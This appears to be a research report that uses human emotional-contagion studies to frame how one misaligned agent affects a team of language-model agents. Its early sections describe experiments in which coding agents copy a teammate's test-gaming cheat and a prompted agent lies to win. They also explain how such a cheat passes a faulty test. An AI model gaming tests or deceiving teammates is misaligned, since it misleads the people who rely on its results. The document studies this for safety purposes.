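# Emotional Contagion as a Model for How One Misaligned Agent Affects a Team of Language-Model Agents

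## What is being compared

Emotional contagion is the transfer of mood or emotion from one person to another, often without either of them noticing. Psychologists have studied it for decades in pairs, crowds and work groups. More recently, developers have begun running language models in teams, and researchers who study those teams have borrowed the word "contagion" for cases where one member behaves badly and others follow.

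In one experiment, business students acted as a salary committee. Each spoke for one employee, and the group had thirty minutes to divide a limited bonus fund. If they failed to agree, nobody would get a bonus. One member was a confederate, a drama student who worked for the experimenter and whom the others took for a fellow participant. In some groups he sulked, slouching, avoiding eye contact, speaking slowly in a low voice and never smiling. In others he was hostile, calm and warm, or enthusiastic, but his opening speech was the same word for word in every group. On average, students reported a slightly worse mood late in the meeting than before it when he played an unpleasant role, and a slightly better mood when he played a pleasant one.

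The other group consists of programs. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The agents were instructed not to use tricks to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not do the task. They could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. When the file contained a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work.

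In both experiments, one member differs from the others, and the others shift towards it. In the committee room, the actor kept his words the same and varied his manner. Vaid did nearly the opposite, varying the contents of a file, where manner plays little part.

### Mood, emotion and temperament

Hatfield, Bensman and colleagues (2014), in *New Perspectives on Emotional Contagion*, treat contagion as a family of processes, some automatic and some not. They focus on the most basic one, primitive emotional contagion, in which people automatically copy one another's facial expressions, voices, postures and movements, and so their emotions converge. The theory has three stages. A person mimics someone else's expression, the mimicry affects what that person feels, and the person then feels a faint version of the other's emotion. People can also catch a mood more deliberately, by observing how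 others react and adjusting to what seems appropriate.

In the committee experiment, people pass on moods, which are milder than emotions. *Workplace Moods and Emotions* (Totterdell and Niven, 2014) describes moods as temporary but longer-lasting and more diffuse than emotions, and usually not directed at a particular event. Anger at a colleague over a lost file is an emotion, as are fright and pride. Moods include feeling calm, tense, or flat all morning for no reason one could name, and they last minutes to hours. The boundary is not sharp, and Totterdell and Niven note that researchers have classed happiness as both a mood and an emotion.

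Temperament is a person's stable tendency, over years, to feel one way more than another. A gloomy person sends out more gloomy signals than a cheerful one and so may affect a group's mood, but the rest of the group won't acquire a gloomy temperament in half an hour. It is less clear whether one agent's disposition can spread to other agents.

### Agents, contexts and teams

A language model is a program that takes text and produces more text to follow it. Developers train it on vast amounts of human writing and then on human judgements of its answers. Its weights, the internal numbers that training sets, then normally stay fixed while people use it.

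An agent is a language model that acts through tools and messages with little human direction. It works in a loop. The model writes a request, such as to read a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing its next request. Vaid's agents had five tools, for listing files, reading a file, writing a file, running the visible tests, and submitting their work with a note. Each agent could make at most 20 tool calls.

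A model's context is all the text it can read when it produces its next output. The context begins with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that usually comes from the developer. The user's request, the contents of files, the results of tools and any messages from other agents come after it. What the user types is only a small part of the context, according to *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models.

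A teammate influences an agent mainly through the agent's context. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) names three things that distinguish one agent from another: the underlying model, the software around it, and the context. Unless it tampers with the software, one agent can therefore change another's behaviour only by changing the text it receives. Tone of voice and posture can affect an agent only if someone describes them in words.

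An agent team is a set of agents that work on a shared task and read one another's messages, code or files. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) adds that the members may have different roles and different lines of communication, which determine who reads what, and asks whether agents that behave well alone still do so in a team. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes five common arrangements. In the simplest, one agent produces work and another checks it, and they repeat this until the checker accepts the work or the attempts run out. In another, a lead agent gives parts of a task to subagents, each of which works in its own context and returns only a summary of its findings. Longer-lived workers can also take tasks from a common queue and keep their contexts between tasks. Agents can post messages under topics that other agents subscribe to, or they can all read and write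 the same database, file system or document without a coordinator.

A subagent's deviant output reaches its peers only if the lead agent passes it on, whereas any agent that looks in a shared record can see the deviant outputs stored there. A shared record is a file or log in which agents see their teammates' earlier work, and Vaid's file is an example. Each transmission from one agent to the next is called a hop.

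### Three kinds of deviance

In this report, an agent is misaligned when its behaviour departs from what its developers or users want, whatever its motive. The deviant agent is the one misaligned member of the team, whether experimenters planted it or it went wrong by itself. A planted agent may be following its own instructions exactly, but it is still deviant because its behaviour departs from the team's task.

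Agents can be deviant in tone, in disposition or in conduct, and researchers measure these in different ways.

Tone, the emotion in what an agent writes or otherwise expresses, is the closest match to the sulking actor. In *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026), a language model controls each member of a simulated crowd. It appraises what that member can perceive and updates the member's emotional state, so the researchers can introduce alarm at one point and track its spread. Tone need not do any harm, since an agent can write gloomy messages and still produce excellent code.

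A disposition is a general tendency, such as cooperation or ruthlessness. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had three agents play games in which each player's gain conflicted with the good of the group. In some games, one player's system prompt told it to win by any means and to lie if necessary. Before and after play, the researchers asked an agent with a neutral prompt yes/no questions. Its score on a trait was the share of its answers that matched the trait, from 0 to 1. Chang and colleagues call the spread of bad behaviour through such interaction "misalignment contagion".

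In people, disposition would be temperament, which emotional contagion by definition does not change. An agent's disposition depends partly on training, which a few hours of conversation cannot undo, but also on a paragraph of instructions, which later text may weaken. So if dispositions do spread among agents, that would not follow from the theory of emotional contagion in people.

Conduct is what an agent does. The main example is cheating, which the technical literature calls reward hacking. An agent cheats when it passes an automated check without doing the task the check is meant to test. In Vaid's experiments, a cheat might be code that recognises the faulty test's input and returns the wrong answer that the test is written to accept. A detector flagged suspicious submissions, and a language model that was not told the experimental condition then confirmed or rejected each flag.

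An agent can show one of these three without the others. A courteous agent may cheat, and an agent with a ruthless prompt may cooperate because doing so serves its goals. A questionnaire score is also weaker evidence than conduct, since it records only what a model says it would do. Evidence that tone spreads therefore does not show that cheating spreads, although the word "contagion" makes the two easy to confuse.

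### What the comparison predicts

Research on people suggests six things about a team with one deviant agent. Even in people, the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

1. Teammates move towards the deviant. They should resemble it more than agents without exposure to it do. That control group is essential, because agents that run on the same model tend to act alike in the same situation anyway, and two of them may hit on the same cheat separately. Movement in another direction would be a puzzle, though a familiar one: as Hatfield and colleagues discuss, an angry face sometimes produces fear in the person who sees it.

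2. One member outweighs the average. Take four agents of which one always cheats and three never do, and compare them with four that each cheat a quarter of the time. The averages are equal. If the average settled the matter, the two teams would end up in the same place, and the comparison predicts that they will not.

3. Bad spreads more than good. People tend to notice unpleasant events sooner and give them more weight. The fair test for agents sets a bad example against an equally strong good one, and this is awkward to arrange. An agent that already behaves well 96% of the time has a long way to fall and almost no room to improve.

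4. Forceful expression spreads more. A loud, fast, intent speaker draws attention and is easier to read than a listless one. The written counterpart might be emphatic wording or sheer repetition. If agents respond to the content of a message and ignore its force, this prediction fails.

5. The effect fades with time and distance. Moods pass, and a mood caught second-hand should be fainter than the original. Among agents, distance means hops. The reproduction factor, R, is the number by which a small share of deviant outputs is multiplied at each hop, so that a starting share p becomes roughly p × R<sup>n</sup> after n hops, for as long as it stays small. With R at 1.5, a share of 2% grows to about 10% in four hops. With R at 0.5 it shrinks to about one output in 800. Fading with distance requires an R below 1. Time is harder to translate, because a sentence in a log file is as fresh after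 a month as after a minute. What can end its influence is deletion, or a new agent that never reads it.

6. It changes cooperation. Good moods make people more helpful and readier to concede a point, and bad moods go with conflict. The counterpart would be a team whose members share less information, check less of one another's work or break more agreements. An agent that copies one cheat and otherwise works with its teammates as before has not met this prediction.

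### Outcome and mechanism

All six predictions could come true without any agent catching another's mood, because predictions drawn from an analogy can be correct even when the outcomes have a different cause.

Vaid's discussion offers two explanations for copied cheating. The first is that the next agent takes the label "accepted" as permission, a sign that the team tolerates the trick. The second is that the teammate's entry provides a method, because every honest solution fails the faulty test and the entry contains code that passes. Neither explanation involves feeling, but either would make teammates more likely to cheat, as a mood would.

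An experimenter can tell the accounts apart by changing one thing at a time. If agents treat the label as permission, changing it should change their behavior even when the code stays the same. If they are copying a method, the behavior should spread without any label, provided they can see the code. Testing the mood account requires changing the manner of a message while keeping its content constant, as in the committee experiment. People pass on ideas mostly through words, but they pass on feelings more through face, posture and voice. Because agents exchange text, the spread of ideas or norms is, on that ground alone, a more natural human parallel than the spread of moods.

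The analogy could still partly hold. An agent has no facial muscles to supply the feedback that Hatfield and colleagues describe, but emotion vectors might do a similar job. These are patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to emotion concepts and influence the model's output. If a hostile message strengthened the reading agent's anger vector, and the stronger vector made that agent less cooperative, then humans and agents would share a mechanism in a loose functional sense. This would leave open whether the model felt anything. The simulated crowd in *How Affect Propagates* cannot settle the point, and the paper warns against reading it as evidence of felt emotion or as a validated model of human crowds.

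Emotional contagion in humans is also less settled than the analogy assumes. *Emotional Contagion as a Precursor to Collective Emotions* (Hatfield, Forbes and Rapson, 2013) reports that theorists are deeply divided over how much bodily feedback matters, and that nobody knows whether the process that passes an emotion from one person to another also synchronizes a whole crowd.

The outcome may be enough to show whether one bad agent endangers a team, but the cause matters for stopping the spread. If agents caught moods, a calmer or more cheerful teammate should help. If they take an "accepted" label for permission, the fix is to correct the label. If they are copying a method, the fix is to remove that method's code from the file.

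## How mood passes between people in a group

*Emotional Contagion* (1994), a book by the psychologists Elaine Hatfield, John Cacioppo and Richard Rapson, gives the usual explanation of how emotions spread. People pay attention to someone, mimic that person, get feedback from their own bodies, and then feel the emotion. This process depends on people seeing or hearing each other, so it may not apply well to people who exchange only text, as language-model agents do. People can also pick up an emotion more deliberately, by judging how they ought to feel, which is slower but doesn't obviously require seeing a face.

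### From attention to feeling

Attention comes first because people can't copy an expression they haven't noticed. Forceful people are likely to be more contagious because they draw more attention. In 1981 the psychologists Howard Friedman and Ronald Riggio had people sit and look at one another in silence for two minutes. Moods passed more strongly from expressive people to unexpressive ones than the other way round.

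Mimicry follows very quickly. Researchers usually measure it with electrodes over two facial muscles, one that pulls up the corners of the mouth in a smile and one that draws the eyebrows together in a frown. Seeing a face for three or four tenths of a second can be enough to activate the matching muscle, and Hatfield and colleagues cite experiments in which people found the response hard to suppress. People also copy posture, speech patterns and tone of voice. People who only hear laughter tend to smile, so the copying can cross from one sense to another. When experimenters kept listeners from making the matching facial movements, the listeners had more trouble processing the sounds and felt less of the emotion.

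The least intuitive step is feedback, in which a person's own smile is said to make them slightly happier. Some researchers have tested this by asking people to exaggerate or play down their natural reactions, and others by tricking them into a particular expression. People who exaggerated generally rated films as funnier and electric shocks as more painful. The effect seems to be specific, since people who adopt a sad expression feel sad and not angry. In 2011 the psychologists David Neal and Tanya Chartrand studied people who had recently had injections of Botox, which paralyses facial muscles, and found them worse than others at identifying emotions. People wearing a gel that made the skin resist the muscles, and so forced them to exaggerate their movements, were better at it. Both results concern recognising an emotion, though, which a person can do without catching it.

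In a 1992 experiment by Hsee, Hatfield and Chemtob, participants relied heavily on what another person claimed to feel when judging that person's emotions, but their own emotions followed the person's non-verbal behaviour more closely. This shows that the emotion people recognise in someone can differ from the one they catch. If this holds generally, readers of a gloomy written message may recognise that the sender is gloomy without their own mood changing much.

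An angry face can frighten people instead of making them angry, which is awkward for the theory. Hatfield and colleagues reply that the observer catches the anger for an instant before recognising the danger and becoming afraid. They suggest that people who enjoy a rival's suffering may likewise share the pain briefly before feeling pleasure, though they concede that nobody knows whether this happens. They may be right, but their reply makes the theory hard to refute, because catching an emotion too briefly to record would produce the same data as not catching it.

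### Comparing moods

People can also come to share someone else's mood by consciously thinking about it. Hatfield, Forbes and Rapson (2013) note that early writers, including Adam Smith, used conscious reasoning and imagination to explain how people share feelings. The modern version is social comparison, in which someone who is unsure how to react uses other people's moods as a guide. The idea owes much to the psychologist Stanley Schachter, who found in the 1950s that people expecting painful electric shocks preferred to wait with others who expected them too. He suggested that they wanted to compare feelings.

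Here a person treats someone else's mood as information. A committee member who sees a colleague slump may conclude that the negotiation is going badly and lose heart as a result. If she knew he had slept badly, she would not take the slump as a sign of how the negotiation was going, and her mood might not change. Such knowledge should have less effect on mimicry, at least at first.

Comparison can stop a mood as well as spread it. Someone who thinks hostility is out of place in a meeting can discount the hostile person and carry on. Comparison also seems better suited to text than mimicry, since a colleague who writes "this is hopeless" gives much the same information as one who slumps. But psychologists have gathered far more evidence on mimicry than on comparison, so it is hard to say how much each contributes in an ordinary meeting.

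### Tests of facial feedback

For many years the best-known evidence for feedback was an experiment that Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Sabine Stepper published in 1988. Participants rated cartoons while holding a pen either with their teeth, which forces the face into something like a smile, or with their lips, which produces something like a pout. They believed the study was about performing tasks with unusual parts of the body, so they presumably didn't know they were smiling. On a scale from 0 to 9, the teeth group rated the cartoons at 5.14 on average, and the lips group at 4.32.

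Wagenmakers, Beek and colleagues (2016), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 17 laboratories, with 1,894 participants left after exclusions. They found a difference of 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.16), compared with 0.82 in the original. Nine of the laboratories found a difference in the predicted direction, about as many as expected by chance, and none found one as large as the original.

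Some defenders of the 1988 result objected that the laboratories had filmed their participants, which might have made them self-conscious. Supporters and critics then designed a new test together, along with researchers who had no strong view. Their study, *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis* (Coles, March and colleagues, 2022), collected data online from 3,878 people in 19 countries. Some participants copied a photograph of a smiling actor, some followed instructions to move particular muscles, and some held a pen between their teeth. Everyone also posed a neutral expression for comparison, and rated their happiness on a 7-point scale after each pose. The main analysis covered only 1,504 people, largely because the researchers excluded anyone who showed any awareness of the study's purpose.

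Copying the actor's smile raised happiness by 0.49 points, and moving the muscles raised it by 0.40. Holding the pen in the mouth raised it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers relaxed their exclusion criteria, the pen effect grew to 0.14, which was clear but tiny. For comparison, looking at mildly pleasant photographs raised happiness by 0.30.

So facial feedback exists, at least for happiness, but it is small. The differences between the three tasks fit less well with a theory of unnoticed contagion. The pen task, which was designed to keep people from realising that they are smiling, had the smallest effect, and people who partly guessed the purpose of the study showed larger effects. Coles and colleagues suggest that the pen result may instead be weak because gripping a pen also uses the muscles for biting and makes for a poor smile. They did not test frowning,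 and the happy poses had no significant effect on anger or anxiety. More recent experiments, in *Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces*, found that holding a pen between the teeth led people to rate happy faces more positively but made no significant difference to their ratings of neutral or angry ones.

Even if mimicry and feedback both happen, contagion might still come about in some other way. Hatfield and colleagues discuss an experiment in which women watched short clips of people expressing anger, sadness, disgust and happiness. The women mimicked the faces and caught the happiness and sadness, but the researchers found no link between how much the women mimicked and what they felt. *Mimicking and sharing emotions* reports a later study in which viewers' facial activity partly explained the emotions they went on to feel. The researchers recorded facial movements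 but did not control them, so something else, such as how closely a viewer was watching, might account for both the movements and the emotions.

### Whom people copy

Hess and Fischer (2013), in *Emotional Mimicry as Social Regulation*, dispute the mimicry step. They reviewed 40 published studies and found that the great majority had tested only happiness and anger. Evidence that people copy other specific emotions was thin. For example, eight studies had looked for mimicry of fear, but only one detected it in the muscle that raises the eyebrows in a frightened face. Hess and Fischer conclude that the studies support little more than the claim that people respond to pleasant faces with pleasant ones and to unpleasant faces with unpleasant ones.

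People can also match someone's expression without copying it. Someone who frowns at an angry man may share his anger or may dislike being glared at. Hess and Fischer use "mimicry" only for shared reactions, but most of the experiments do not separate the two cases. Similarly, when everyone in a group with one unpleasant member becomes irritable, they may have caught his irritation or may be irritated with him.

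Hess and Fischer argue that people copy those they are willing to be friendly with. Observers mimic politicians less when they disagree with them. They also copy the happy and sad faces of a character described to them as good more than those of a bad one. In competition the reaction can reverse, and people smile at an opponent's pain. In one experiment, people copied anger only when it was clearly directed at a common enemy. Hess and Fischer also cite a 1991 count by Hinsz and Tomhave in shopping centres, shops and a library, in which passers-by returned 53% of smiles but only 7% of frowns.

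That count fits poorly with the prediction that bad moods spread more than good ones. The evidence is inconclusive, because an observer in a shop would miss a faint frown that an electrode would detect, and a person can become gloomier without frowning. But later work is consistent with the count. Olszanowski and Tołopiło (2024), in *Anger?*, note that researchers seldom observe mimicry of anger in social settings. Fischer and Hess, in *Mimicking emotions*, say that people's goals largely drive facial mimicry, and that people unconsciously refrain from it when they want to keep their distance.

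Hatfield and colleagues object that Hess and Fischer define context so broadly that no expression could lack it, because they count even the age and sex visible in any face. They also report that for decades they and their students tried repeatedly to show that people catch more emotion from those they like or resemble, and failed each time, even with increasingly elaborate designs. They suspect that contagion is often too widespread for such factors to matter. The disagreement is partly about timing, since a fast automatic reaction could come first and a judgement about the other person could override it a moment later.

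### The salary committee in detail

Most of this evidence comes from individuals looking at pictures or clips. The salary-committee experiment, published in 2002, tested contagion in a live group. Barsade (2014) later described it for managers in *Faster than a Speeding Text*. Ninety-four business undergraduates took part in 29 groups, each made up of two to four students and the same actor. Each student had two conflicting aims: to get a large bonus for the employee they represented and to spend the fund in the company's best interest.

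The actor's four roles combined two levels of pleasantness with two levels of energy. In every group he spoke first, gave the same opening speech, suggested the same bonus if anyone asked, and made concessions in set amounts. He improvised much of what he said after the speech, so his wording varied. The experimenter told him to vary only the feeling and keep the information constant, and she checked that he did. Students noticed the differences in manner, rating his pleasantness on a 9-point scale at 6.59 in the pleasant roles and 3.89 in the unpleasant ones.

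The students rated their own mood before the meeting on ten adjectives, such as "happy", "warm" and "gloomy", again on a 9-point scale. After the meeting, they rated how they had felt during its second half. Trained coders also watched video of the students, without seeing the actor or knowing which role he had played, and rated each student's pleasantness every two minutes on a scale from 1 to 5.

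| Actor's role | Change in students' self-rated mood | Coders' rating of students' mood |
|---|---|---|
| Calm and warm (pleasant, low energy) | +0.66 | 2.76 |
| Enthusiastic (pleasant, high energy) | +0.16 | 2.75 |
| Sulking (unpleasant, low energy) | −0.07 | 2.25 |
| Hostile (unpleasant, high energy) | −0.44 | 2.41 |

On average, self-rated mood rose by 0.41 with the pleasant actor and fell by 0.26 with the unpleasant one. (The published article gives the fall as 0.57 in one place, but the figures for the two unpleasant roles support 0.26.) The coders' average ratings were 2.75 and 2.33 respectively. The two self-rated changes differ by 0.67 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations, which is a real but moderate difference. It is more convincing because the students and the coders agree, and neither measure depends on the other.

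The experiment shows that pleasant and unpleasant colleagues leave a group in different moods. It cannot show how far each moved the group from the mood it would otherwise have been in, because half an hour of bargaining might itself raise or lower people's moods, and no group had a neutral actor or met without an actor.

Two of the experimenter's predictions failed. One was that unpleasant moods would spread more than pleasant ones, but she found no significant difference. The lack of a neutral condition weakens this test too. If an ordinary meeting raised students' moods by 0.1, the pleasant actor would have added 0.31 and the unpleasant one would have taken away 0.36, so the unpleasant actor's effect would be the larger of the two instead of the smaller.

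She had also expected a mood to spread more when the actor expressed it with more energy, and again found no such effect. Energy did affect students' ratings of their own mood. Averaged over the pleasant and unpleasant roles, these ratings rose by about 0.3 points with the low-energy actor and fell by about 0.14 with the high-energy one. The coders saw no such difference. She suggested afterwards that students may have found open hostility so inappropriate that they paid it less attention, and that a depressed person withdraws and so has less chance to affect anyone. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them.

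### Cooperation, conflict and perceived performance

The coders saw more cooperation (a correlation of 0.44) and less conflict (−0.42) in groups whose members looked happier to them. Those groups also divided the money more evenly (a correlation of −0.37 with the spread of members' shares). Students whose mood improved rated themselves as more cooperative, and the other members of their groups rated them that way too. These students also thought they had performed better, but the study did not measure their actual performance.

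The evidence on cooperation is weaker than the evidence on mood. The experimenter assigned the actor's role at random, but she could not assign the students' moods, and her analysis linked cooperation to those moods. A smooth, cooperative negotiation could have put people in a good mood, rather than the reverse. Whether the actor was pleasant barely correlated with individual cooperation (0.09 with students' ratings of their own cooperativeness and −0.06 with the ratings their fellow members gave them). The coders' scores for cooperation and conflict had a correlation of −0.92, so they amount to roughly one finding.

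The even division of money is the most useful result because it records what people did. But it was related to mood only when the coders rated the mood. When students rated their own, the correlation was −0.19 and not significant. The experiment is good evidence that one member's manner can shift a group's mood, and weaker evidence that the shift changes how the group works.

In her account for managers, Barsade makes the stronger claim that groups with a pleasant actor showed more cooperation and less conflict. She adds that the students had "no inkling" of his influence and attributed their decisions to their own negotiating skill or the merits of the candidates. This is believable, because people often fail to name the causes of their behaviour, but the students' ratings of the actor show that they did notice his mood. The 2002 article left it to future research to determine how aware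 people are of contagion as it occurs.

### Moods in working teams

In *Evidence of Mood Linkage in Work Groups* (1998), Totterdell, Kellett and colleagues studied working teams of nurses and accountants. They found that a person's mood tended to rise and fall with their teammates' moods, even after allowing for work problems the team shared. In *Catching Moods and Hitting Runs* (2000), Totterdell found the same link among professional cricketers, after allowing for how the match was going. The link was stronger for players who were older, happier and more committed to the team.

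Bartel and Saavedra (2000), in *The Collective Construction of Work Group Moods*, observed meetings of 70 varied work groups. Members' moods had converged, and outside observers could recognise a group's mood as well as its members could. Moods converged more in groups with stable membership, members who depended on one another in their work, and norms for managing moods. The link with norms fits comparison at least as well as it fits mimicry.

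Unlike the students in the salary committees, these groups were more likely to converge on unpleasant moods than on pleasant ones. The setting might explain the difference, since colleagues who have to keep working together can't dismiss a hostile member as easily as students in a class exercise can. But the field studies measured moods that people shared at the same time and didn't control who started them. A tight deadline or a bad manager can depress a whole team at once, and statistical controls remove only the shared causes that the researchers measured. The field studies support the committee experiment by showing that moods align in real teams, but we have to rely on the experiment for evidence that one member's mood changes the others'.

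*Emotions spread like contagious diseases* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on people and other animals. It lists two gaps in that research that matter here: how positive emotions spread, and how emotions spread in virtual spaces.

### When people have only text

The psychologist Albert Mehrabian's figure that words supply only 7% of what people understand about another person's feelings comes from narrow experiments in which people judged a speaker's feelings from single words in different tones of voice. People often cite it to argue that emotion travels mainly through the face and voice, but it does not apply to a paragraph, let alone an hour-long exchange of messages. It is therefore not a reason to dismiss contagion through text alone.

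Olszanowski and Wróbel (2024) argue in *Why we mimic emotions even when no one is watching* that explanations of why people copy facial expressions may not apply when people can't see each other, as in an online meeting with the cameras off. People in such a meeting can still hear each other's voices, but written messages carry none of the signals that the theory of mimicry was designed to explain.

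Moods pass between people even when they communicate only by text. In *I'm Sad You're Sad*, Hancock, Gee and colleagues (2008) put one member of each pair into either a bad or a neutral mood and had the pair talk by text chat. Those in a bad mood wrote less, replied more slowly and used more sad words. Their partners picked this up and ended up in worse moods than people who had chatted with someone in a neutral mood. A long pause or a curt reply in text chat can therefore convey some of what a sigh conveys in person.

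Cheshin, Rafaeli and Bos (2011), in *Anger and Happiness in Virtual Teams*, studied a setting closer to that of an agent team, in which four people worked together and communicated only in writing. One member was a confederate who wrote either happy or angry messages and, independently, was either flexible or unyielding about the task. Both the messages and the behaviour influenced how the teammates felt. The teammates also read emotion into the behaviour alone, taking flexibility as a sign of happiness and inflexibility as a sign of anger.

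This blurs the distinction between what a member does and his manner. The committee experiment tried to separate the two by having the actor vary his manner while keeping the same position on the money. In a text-only team, teammates have so little else to go on that they treat what a member does as part of his manner. This also favours comparison over mimicry as an explanation of how mood spreads, since a negotiating position gives the reader no expression to copy.

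The largest experiment by far took place on Facebook. For one week in January 2012, the company altered the news feeds, or lists of friends' posts, of 689,003 users. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. The software hid some of the posts containing positive words from one group of users and some of those containing negative words from another. Control groups lost a similar number of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

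Compared with the control group, users who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, by 0.1 percentage points (one word in a thousand), and slightly more negative ones. Users who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative words, by 0.07 percentage points, and slightly more positive ones. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations, around a thirtieth of the gap in self-rated mood between the two kinds of salary committee. This comparison is rough because Facebook changed only part of what people read and measured a different outcome. The authors argued that even a tiny effect matters across hundreds of millions of users, which may be true, but an effect this small would be too small to notice in a team of five.

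Many people objected that the users had not knowingly agreed to take part, and the journal published an expression of concern about consent. Panger (2016), in *Reassessing the Facebook Experiment*, questioned whether the word counts were a valid measure of how users felt. The program that sorted the posts looked for words on a list, so it would score "not happy" as positive and could not recognise sarcasm. Kross and colleagues (2019) asked Facebook users about their feelings during the day and found that counts of emotional words in their posts did not track those feelings, although human judges who read the same posts did better.

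Users might also have changed what they wrote without feeling any different. Someone whose feed has turned sombre may hesitate to post a cheerful holiday photo. As the paper points out, simple copying cannot explain why people wrote more negative words after seeing fewer positive ones. But either a change of mood or a sense of what is appropriate to post could explain it. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have had to ask users how they felt, which they did not do.

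## When one member moves a group further than its average predicts

If the moods of people in a group drifted towards their average, one gloomy member in a team of five would account for a fifth of the result. The saying that one bad apple spoils the barrel implies that such a member counts for more. To test this, researchers need a way to describe the group that distinguishes one extreme member from a general tendency, and some of the usual descriptions do this better than others.

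### Describing a group's make-up

In *Work Teams Have Emotions, Too*, Barsade and Gibson (2014) summarise for managers a framework they first published in 1998, which combines two views of group emotion. The bottom-up view is that members' own moods and temperaments add up to the mood of the team. The top-down view is that the group shapes its members, for example through norms about which feelings they may show, and that the result goes beyond the average of what each person brought. Kelly and Barsade (2001), in *Mood and emotions in small groups and work teams*, also start from what individuals bring, including emotional intelligence as well as feelings.

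The simplest bottom-up measure is the mean, but researchers also use the lowest score, the highest score and the spread of scores. Suppose three teams of five people rate their moods from 1 (miserable) to 9 (delighted). Everyone in the first team scores 5, the second has four 6s and a 1, and the third has four 4s and a 9. All three teams average 5, so the mean doesn't distinguish them. The standard deviation is 0 in the first team and 2 in both of the others, so it doesn't show whether the outlier is miserable or delighted. The lowest score differs across all three teams. Skewness, which measures how lopsided the scores are, also distinguishes them. *Personality configurations in teams* (2020) applies it to the tendency towards negative feelings in 62 student teams.

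These measures can describe either passing moods or stable temperaments. Kim and Choi (2026) criticize research on teams for mostly studying passing moods and neglecting temperament. But nearly all the evidence on the lowest-scoring member comes from personality questionnaires, which measure temperament. That evidence is therefore about how a difficult person affects a team over months, and only indirectly about whether others catch that person's mood.

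Barsade, Ward and colleagues (2000), in *To Your Heart's Content*, studied temperament in 62 top management teams in the United States. Where executives differed more in natural cheerfulness, chief executives shared decisions less and the companies did worse financially. Teams that were both mixed and low in cheerfulness had the most conflict and the least cooperation. Differences in negative temperament, such as anxiety or hostility, had no significant effects. One anxious or hostile executive among calm ones would increase those differences, so the study does not support the bad-apple idea, although the spread of temperament across a team is an imprecise measure of one member's effect.

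### The lowest-scoring member

The best evidence that the worst member matters comes from a 1998 study of 51 manufacturing teams by Barrick and colleagues. *How, When, and Why Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, a review by Felps, Mitchell and Byington (2006), reports the results. The lowest agreeableness score on a team correlated with how well the team communicated (0.50), how much conflict it had (−0.51) and how fairly members thought they shared the work (0.62). The lowest score predicted such outcomes substantially better than the team's average or highest score, which surprised the researchers. The correlation with how well the team did its job was weaker, at 0.32, and with only 51 teams the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.55.

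A laboratory study by Camacho and Paulus (1995) allows a more direct check on averaging. When asked to come up with ideas, groups of socially anxious people produced 45.8 on average, and groups of socially calm people produced 85.5. If members' contributions averaged out, groups of two anxious and two calm people should have produced about 66. They produced 53.2, much closer to the anxious groups' average. But half the members of the mixed groups were anxious, so the study provides little evidence about how a single deviant affects a group.

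The lowest score can also predict a team's results even if members don't influence each other. The psychologist Ivan Steiner pointed out in 1972 that in some tasks a group does only as well as its weakest member. Climbers roped together, for example, move at the pace of the slowest, even though the others could still climb faster. This could explain why the lowest score is linked to performance, but it explains less well why teams with one disagreeable member communicate badly and quarrel.

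Bell (2007), in *Deep-level composition variables as predictors of team performance*, pooled the available studies. The agreeableness of a team's least agreeable member strongly predicted its performance in real workplaces, but the effects of personality were negligible in laboratories. Perhaps this is because a difficult person needs weeks to wear a team down, and a laboratory group breaks up after an hour or so. But studies of existing teams do not control who joins them, and a badly run team may make its members disagreeable.

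Other meta-analyses suggest that the worst member matters most when members depend on each other's work, and that the effect is modest. Prewett, Walvoord and colleagues (2009), in *The Team Personality–Team Performance Relationship Revisited*, found that a team's lowest personality scores and the spread of its scores were related to performance only in tasks where members frequently pass work to one another. *Personality and team performance*, a meta-analysis from 2006, reports that teams did better when their members were more conscientious on average (0.20) and worse when members differed more in conscientiousness (−0.24). For agreeableness, the figures were 0.24 and −0.12. Qu (2024), in *Deep-level team composition predicting team processes and effectiveness*, found that personality had significant but fairly small effects on performance, and that cognitive ability mattered more.

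### Bad apples

Felps and colleagues wanted to explain how one person could have such an effect. They define a bad apple as someone whose persistent behaviour does disproportionate harm to how a group works, and they describe three types. The first withholds effort and relies on the work of others. The second constantly expresses a bad mood or a pessimistic attitude. The third breaks norms of respect, such as by mocking, insulting or publicly embarrassing teammates.

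They leave out theft, cheating and sabotage, which they see as harming the organisation and not the teammates. A coding agent that games a test would therefore not be a bad apple in their sense. They also leave out people who try hard but lack ability, because teammates tend to sympathise with them and make up for what they can't do.

Teammates respond in three ways. They may try to change the person's behaviour. At the Hawthorne plant, the site of early studies of factory work, men hit a slacker on the upper arm and criticised his laziness, which worked better than supervision or financial incentives. They may instead reject the person, by expelling him or by leaving him out of decisions and rearranging the work so that nobody depends on him. Felps and colleagues expect a team to recover easily if either response succeeds, though they acknowledge there is little evidence on this.

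Both responses take power. Teammates may lack it because the offender is their boss, has friends higher up or knows something nobody else knows, or because a weak leader won't act. They are then left with defensiveness, or trying to protect themselves. They lose their temper, take revenge, pretend nothing is wrong, take long breaks to cheer themselves up or withdraw from the team.

Defensiveness spreads the harm because each person's self-protection harms the others. Someone who cuts back to avoid being exploited gives the next person a reason to cut back too. In a 2003 experiment by Chen and Bachrach, groups had to contribute to a common good over several rounds, and one persistent free rider led the others to give much less. Felps and colleagues suggest that the others wanted to get even but could not punish the free rider without also hurting one another. People who lose their temper may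 take it out on blameless colleagues. In one survey, over 90% of people whom a colleague had treated badly said they had discussed it with somebody else.

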